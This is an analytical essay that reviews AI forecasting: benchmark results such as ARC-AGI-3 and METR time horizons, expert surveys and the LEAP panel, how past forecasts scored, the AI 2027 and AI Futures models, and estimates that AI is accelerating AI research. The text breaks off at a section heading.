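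ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It puts an AI system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and plan. People can solve all the games. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with an adapted setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, so it does not have to work everything out again.

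Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the software around the model. This overstates the software's role, because it contains no solutions to the games, and the reasoning it lets the model keep between moves is something people also remember. But the setup does make a large difference, and it affected the low scores as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Some of the apparent leap since March therefore came from memory that the earlier models had lacked.

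Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal. Models from two companies have now made large gains on a test of exploration and planning without the adapted setup. These results refute the claim that such systems cannot cope with novelty, at least for small worlds with simple rules. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

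Chollet's wider point about efficient learning is still in dispute. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Models can now learn a small game in few moves, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They also store what they learn in the game as notes. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, agents record confirmed rules and failed guesses in files, and playing the games does not change the model's parameters. That may be enough for many jobs, since people rely on notes as well. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, of inventing new ideas, which ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to measure. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, and its proof with AI in November 2026 suggests that models may already have some ability to invent new ideas.

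Marcus (2026) restated his position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, after ARC Prize reported that the model described each game in a compact shorthand of logical rules. He had argued for symbolic models of the world for years, and he called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, since the model did better by using symbols. But many people took his earlier argument to mean that deep learning would stall without a fundamentally different design. As he acknowledges, little is known about how Astra works, so it is unclear whether OpenAI built in the symbolic reasoning or the network learned it. If the network learned it, the result supports the scaling side at least as much as it supports Marcus.

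He still doubts that such abilities are reliable on open-ended, real-world tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests this more directly than puzzles do. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often human judges found the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No program can mark most of this work, so the rise is evidence against Marcus's prediction that gains would stay in mathematics and programming. The best agent is still far from HLMI, since it falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

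Models also still give wrong answers when they should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Marcus was right that more compute would not fix this by itself, since two of the most capable models have rates of at least 50%. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem without abandoning large language models.

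## 2022 to 2026: expert surveys move earlier and are scored

Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving barely changed, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 it moved up to 2047. Researchers and professional forecasters have made many short-range predictions that can now be checked. They mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but were mostly right that it would not yet have changed the economy much.

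### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 2016 survey with almost the same questions. Between June and August 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML replied. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two and offered them $50 each. It reached about 18,500 people in October 2023, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

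| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 |

News reports concentrated on the 13-year change in the median. The year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving moved by only two years, and in the 2016 survey it had been 2025. A government worried about an early arrival therefore had nearly as much reason to prepare before the 2023 survey as after it.

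The HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption, so its dates leave out delays from a war and perhaps from a deliberate slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Testing the explanations for the 13-year shift

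The change is probably not due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who gave their answers in years and found a p-value of 0.0001. If researchers' opinions had stayed the same, a difference that large would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys.

The wider group of respondents does not explain the shift either. Where the team checked, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample. The method of building the curves also did not change in any important way, since corrections to the code and data moved the 2022 date by only a year.

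The format of the question still had a large effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the surveys. But both surveys used both formats, so the shift suggests that researchers had changed their answers, and perhaps their views. Even the 34-year estimate is shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers.

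The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the two surveys. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and then two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. It is less clear whether researchers had learned something new about the pace of progress or simply begun to take the idea of human-level AI more seriously.

Their other answers changed much less. In 2023, 60% said progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Gato had all appeared before the 2022 survey, yet its forecast date for human-level AI was almost the same as in 2016.

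The forecasts for particular tasks also seem to have moved much less than the HLMI date. Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. On average the predicted date moved one year earlier, though for 11 tasks it moved later. In 2019, by contrast, many task dates had moved earlier while the HLMI date barely changed.

The contrast is smaller if we compare waiting times. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, so both fell by about 35%. Someone who expected AI to do a task by 2030 in the 2022 survey, and by 2029 a year later, had cut the wait from eight years to six, or by 25%. Researchers may have decided that everything was coming sooner and shortened all their estimates by a similar proportion. That would be a reasonable reaction to surprising progress, but the new dates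 would then be adjustments to old ones that had little basis.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date from past progress. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. If a researcher joined five years ago and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance since then, the estimate is 20 more years. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date, but only weakly, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest.

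### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Because of the delay, one of its forecasts was obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Respondents' median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By November 2026, one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, had been proved with AI.

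### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Surveys that take nearly two years to publish are of limited use when AI changes this fast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly and publishes the results within weeks or months. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also surveys the public for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

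In that round the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Performance.** In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025.
- **Cost.** Running the system costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

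The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put this probability at 80% and, assuming it happens, the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The institute's own heading describes this as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread. The 2050 date applies only if the panel does agree before 2100, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by 0.8:

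| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the median answers to two questions, and the typical panellist's own two answers might give a slightly different product. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability but a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047, so their overall median is later than that too.

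The panel's date of 2057 is odd because it is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047. The panel's AGI is an easier standard than HLMI, since the machines can ignore physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as people. The panellists also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. Both differences should have led to an earlier date. The panel includes many people who are not AI researchers, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the questions may explain more.

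### Predicting what a panel will accept

LEAP's question is about when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. Suppose that in 2038 a company sells a system that meets the definition, but most panellists deny that it does until 2045 because it still does badly in one or two unusual occupations. A forecaster who foresaw this should answer 2045.

The institute needed some way to settle the question. Nobody is going to test an AI system against top professionals in every office job, and a vote is cheap and clear. But the vote could lag well behind the technology, as Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms implies, because experts have kept disputing each new sign of progress. It could also come too early, if panellists vote on a general impression of a system before anyone has tried it in most occupations. Most of the people voting in 2050 will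 also be different from those forecasting now, so forecasters have to guess the standards of future panellists.

People may have understood the definition differently. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in the world is a much higher standard than a professional at the 90th percentile.

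A government would want its contingency plan to take effect when a capable system exists, or before, so the date of agreement is too late. LEAP's wording delays the date further by requiring that the system be commercially available. A laboratory could use such a system internally for months before selling it, and the system would not count during that time.

Many panellists apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture by 2040 without a majority calling it AGI. They rated AI's likely importance by that year on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, while the AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of majority agreement by 2039. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one set consists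 of means and the other of medians.

The institute had also asked about this scale in summer 2025. Among the people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed. Superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts and had a poorer record on AI, so it makes sense that their average rose more.

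### How short-range forecasts have scored

The same institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022, and when it scored the results in 2025, it found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists in AI had given it 8.6%.

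In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a more recent set of forecasts, including his own, against actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The table combines his results with the spring 2026 forecasts from LEAP.

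| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
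| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most other people's, and AI still passed those forecasts about a year or more early. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that income from a recent period is scaled up to a full year.

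A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the LEAP round opened in April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the testing organisation METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

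The experts' answers about time horizons are also hard to reconcile. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon has to double about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies a doubling roughly every three years after 2026. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. The more likely explanation seems to be that many panellists did not compare their two answers, though some may have expected progress to stall in 2027.

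Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the older and newer trends, but the newer trend continued. He also tended to expect test scores to rise by a similar number of points each period, when he should have expected proportional growth. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he would expect a later rise from 10% to 12%, but the proportional equivalent is from 10% to 20%.

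The table does not show five independent failures, because a general speedup in AI progress would make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all turn out too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he includes his own forecast that the leading AI companies will reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

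Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed with him in their predictions for GDP and employment. People who predicted both AI's abilities and its economic effects therefore made consistent forecasts about the economy but poor ones about the technology. This fits the distinction that Sarma and colleagues draw between the arrival of AGI and its effect on jobs.

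### Mathematics as a test

The largest miss concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October, Todd notes, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems, followed in November, also made with AI.

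Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind by 2050, 27 years later. In December 2024 the median forecast was about 2054, roughly 30 years away, but AI solved one in less than two years. A median of 2054 leaves only a small chance of such an early success. Even if the respondents had thought the chance was the same every year, which gives unusually high odds of an early success, that median implies only about a 4% chance by November 2026. Most curves people would naturally draw imply less than 1%.

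Almost nobody did much better. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had thought models might solve hard problems with known answers long before they had original insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The answers in the 2023 survey show where researchers went wrong. These are the waits for a 50% chance that they gave for some of the hardest tasks:

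| Task | Wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years |
| HLMI | 24 years |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years |

The order roughly follows how rare the skill is among people. There are far more electricians than mathematicians who can settle a famous conjecture, so the researchers expected robots to wire houses ten years before AI solved one, but AI solved one first. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on vast numbers of attempts, whereas a robot learning to wire houses needs practice in real or simulated buildings.

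The researchers also put the Millennium Prize problem three years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, and HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who hardly ever solve such problems. Still, the answers suggest that researchers expected great mathematics from AI at about the same time as general human ability, or later. AI produced great mathematics while it was still worse than freelance professionals at most projects in the Remote Labor Index. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that the researchers misjudged mathematics, but much weaker evidence that HLMI is close.

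### The record of company leaders

The heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by 4 September it had settled five of its eleven. One had come true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Four had failed:

- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
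- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who did not run an AI company, expected AI to have made radiologists obsolete by 2021.

Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

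The two verdicts are compatible because the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest, and grades each as a hit or a miss. A forecast that comes true nine months late gets the same grade as one that is decades off. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, 18 months after he spoke. His forecast was wrong on the date and on the industry as a whole, but it predicted the direction of events better than most surveys did. Hinton's forecast was much further off, since radiologists are still at work five years after his deadline.

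Todd's rule would triple the estimates of the leaders who said in early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away, giving three to twelve years, or roughly 2029 to 2038. But the rule comes from short forecasts about products their companies were already building, and nobody has shown that it works for a goal whose definition is still in dispute.

### Whether the misses discredit a date near 2050

The argument for a date earlier than 2047 is that HLMI concerns what machines could do, and forecasts of AI capabilities have been too late. The forecasts about GDP and employment have been accurate, but they don't support the 2047 date because they concern adoption.

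Shortening the HLMI forecast in proportion to past errors would go much too far, however. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take a little over five years to reach 97%, and they were close to that after about one. Dividing the 24-year wait for HLMI by five gives 2028. The superforecasters' revenue forecast came true at least five months early, and using that error instead would move the date far less. There is no reason to prefer either factor.

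The misses also come mostly from tasks that a computer can grade, whereas HLMI includes plumbing, surgery and childcare. Researchers have not always erred in the same direction, either. In 2023 they gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of the 18 milestones in both surveys, so they evidently thought the earlier forecasts were too optimistic. A reader who had moved the 2016 dates earlier to correct for pessimism would have made many of them worse.

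The more damaging problem is that so little evidence supported the 2047 date in the first place. When critics doubted that researchers could forecast at all, the 2016 survey team replied that its short-range milestones would provide a test. Researchers have now done badly on the most striking of these milestones. Zhang and colleagues had already found no significant relation between a person's dates for milestones and their date for HLMI, so the misses don't show that 2047 is too late, but they do remove one of the few reasons anyone had offered for trusting that date.

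The survey date is therefore a weak guide, and the recent errors are a reason to expect human-level AI earlier. How much earlier depends on physical and open-ended work, where forecasts have been tested less. Even the LEAP experts, whose overall median is in the late 2050s, gave about a 20% chance that a majority would accept by 2039 that AGI exists. A system that met their definition could be in use some years before the majority agreed.

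## 2025 to 2026: forecasts from measured trends and AI-driven research

From 2025, a few forecasters based their predictions on measurements instead of asking researchers for a date. They first used the length of tasks AI could complete, and later an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development. In November 2026, one group concluded that AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Six months earlier, the LEAP expert panel had predicted AGI around 2050.

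Both measurements show faster progress than most people expected. However, they cover work that needs judgement much less well than work that a computer can mark. Nobody has yet shown that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its first chart of time horizons in March 2025. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

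1. **Time people.** Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. **Test the model.** The model attempts the same tasks.
3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs. A model with a one-hour horizon then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. An employer therefore can't rely on such a model for an hour's work. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself may take only a few minutes.

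### From one hour to 27

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported them.

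METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the horizon had doubled every 185 days (about 6.1 months) in 2024 and every 135 days (about 4.4 months) in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026.

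At the old rate, one hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. The actual rise to 27 hours implies a doubling every 4.2 months over the whole period. This comparison is only a rough check on the 3.6-month figure, because METR added longer and harder tasks during that time.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. At the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

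A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, so the easier stretch before it cannot explain why growth sped up afterwards.

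### Extending the line to a working month

At 2,000 hours a year, a working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. Reaching that length takes 2.6 more doublings at 3.6 months each, or nine and a half months, which gives September 2027.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date it reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
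| 27 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 7 months | Mid-2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 3.6 months | Early 2028 |

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the first date moves by only about four months. The choice of growth rate or success rate matters more.

A model that reached this point might not be human-level AI. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Many jobs depend on knowledge of a particular workplace, on other people, and on deciding what is worth doing. The November update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

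Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR would have to pay for a month's work to time one person on a month-long task, and it needs to time many people on many tasks.

### AI 2027 and how its authors got a date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI matches the best programmers at an AI company in March 2027 and surpasses the best AI researchers in August. By the end of the year it is far better than people at everything. The authors thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were generally later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

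The group estimated the date for programming in two ways. First, they extended METR's trend until the horizon seemed long enough for any programming job at an AI company. Second, they estimated when AI would match top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for difficulties that the tasks leave out, such as working on very large programs without quick feedback. For the later milestones, they estimated how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, and divided that time by the speedup they expected from AI.

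They also gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that as tasks get longer, each doubling in length requires fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, but going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task might require learning something new.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, much of which concerned this assumption. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon within four years, wherever it starts. The table shows when an 80% horizon would reach a working month, counting from March 2025.

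| Horizon in March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, roughly the real figure | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 15 seconds | December 2030 | March 2028 |

With the accelerating curve, making AI sixty times worse at the start delays the result by only eight months, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, not on what AI can currently do. titotal added that the accelerating curve fitted earlier data badly, that a chart the group publicised did not show the curve in its model, and that the code did not always match the written description.

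Eli Lifland, who led the forecasting work, accepted several of these points and corrected the model, but he still thought acceleration was plausible because of the argument about skills. The criticism was justified, since readers could easily have thought the date came from METR's data when it came largely from judgement, though that judgement could still be right. For May 2026, the accelerating curve in the table gives an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, and the steady curve gives 2.2 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours that month, but its error margins are too wide to distinguish between the two curves.

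### Later, then earlier

Around the turn of 2026, the group replaced its method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI and researchers together improve AI. The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The group now forecasts three milestones, none of which is HLMI:

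| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

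SAR could arrive while AI is still poor at teaching or law. For office work, TED-AI is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it has to beat the top experts, but unlike HLMI, it does not require skilled robots.

The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that developers go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The three forecasters judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

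They had also come to prefer another method to time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. The method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

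The forecast's weakest input is its estimate of the current uplift. A METR experiment had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

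According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests.

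| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |
| AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models, which the public cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

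METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

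The estimate still deserves considerable weight because METR had no financial stake in the answer and the result was higher than well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the estimate applies to one company and to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

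### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had estimated a date from biology, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers about ten times faster. Her argument has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to better algorithms.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithms. If they account for half of normal progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for doubt about METR's figures, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
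2. **From algorithms to researchers.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute), and that experiment compute stays on its old trend. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour then has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next ones take more work. A faster pace uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months of this, AI has to help more just to maintain the new pace, and she rounds the figure up to about 10.

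A tenfold speed-up is a much bigger gain than a tenfold increase in staff, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

She calls the figure very uncertain. The second step has the largest effect. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, the requirement would fall from 4–9 times to about 3–5 times. She found it encouraging that Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, but such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

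She is more concerned that the effect could compound, as in I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". That depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose progress that used to take a year now takes six months.

| What happens to the pace | Months for each of the next four "years" of progress | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half as long as the last | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11 months |
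| Each takes as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| Each takes a quarter longer than the last | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 | 35 months |

In the first row, any number of further "years" would fit into twelve months, which is how a simple extrapolation can reach superintelligence within a year. A single measurement of the current pace fits all three rows equally well.

### The forecast of November 2026

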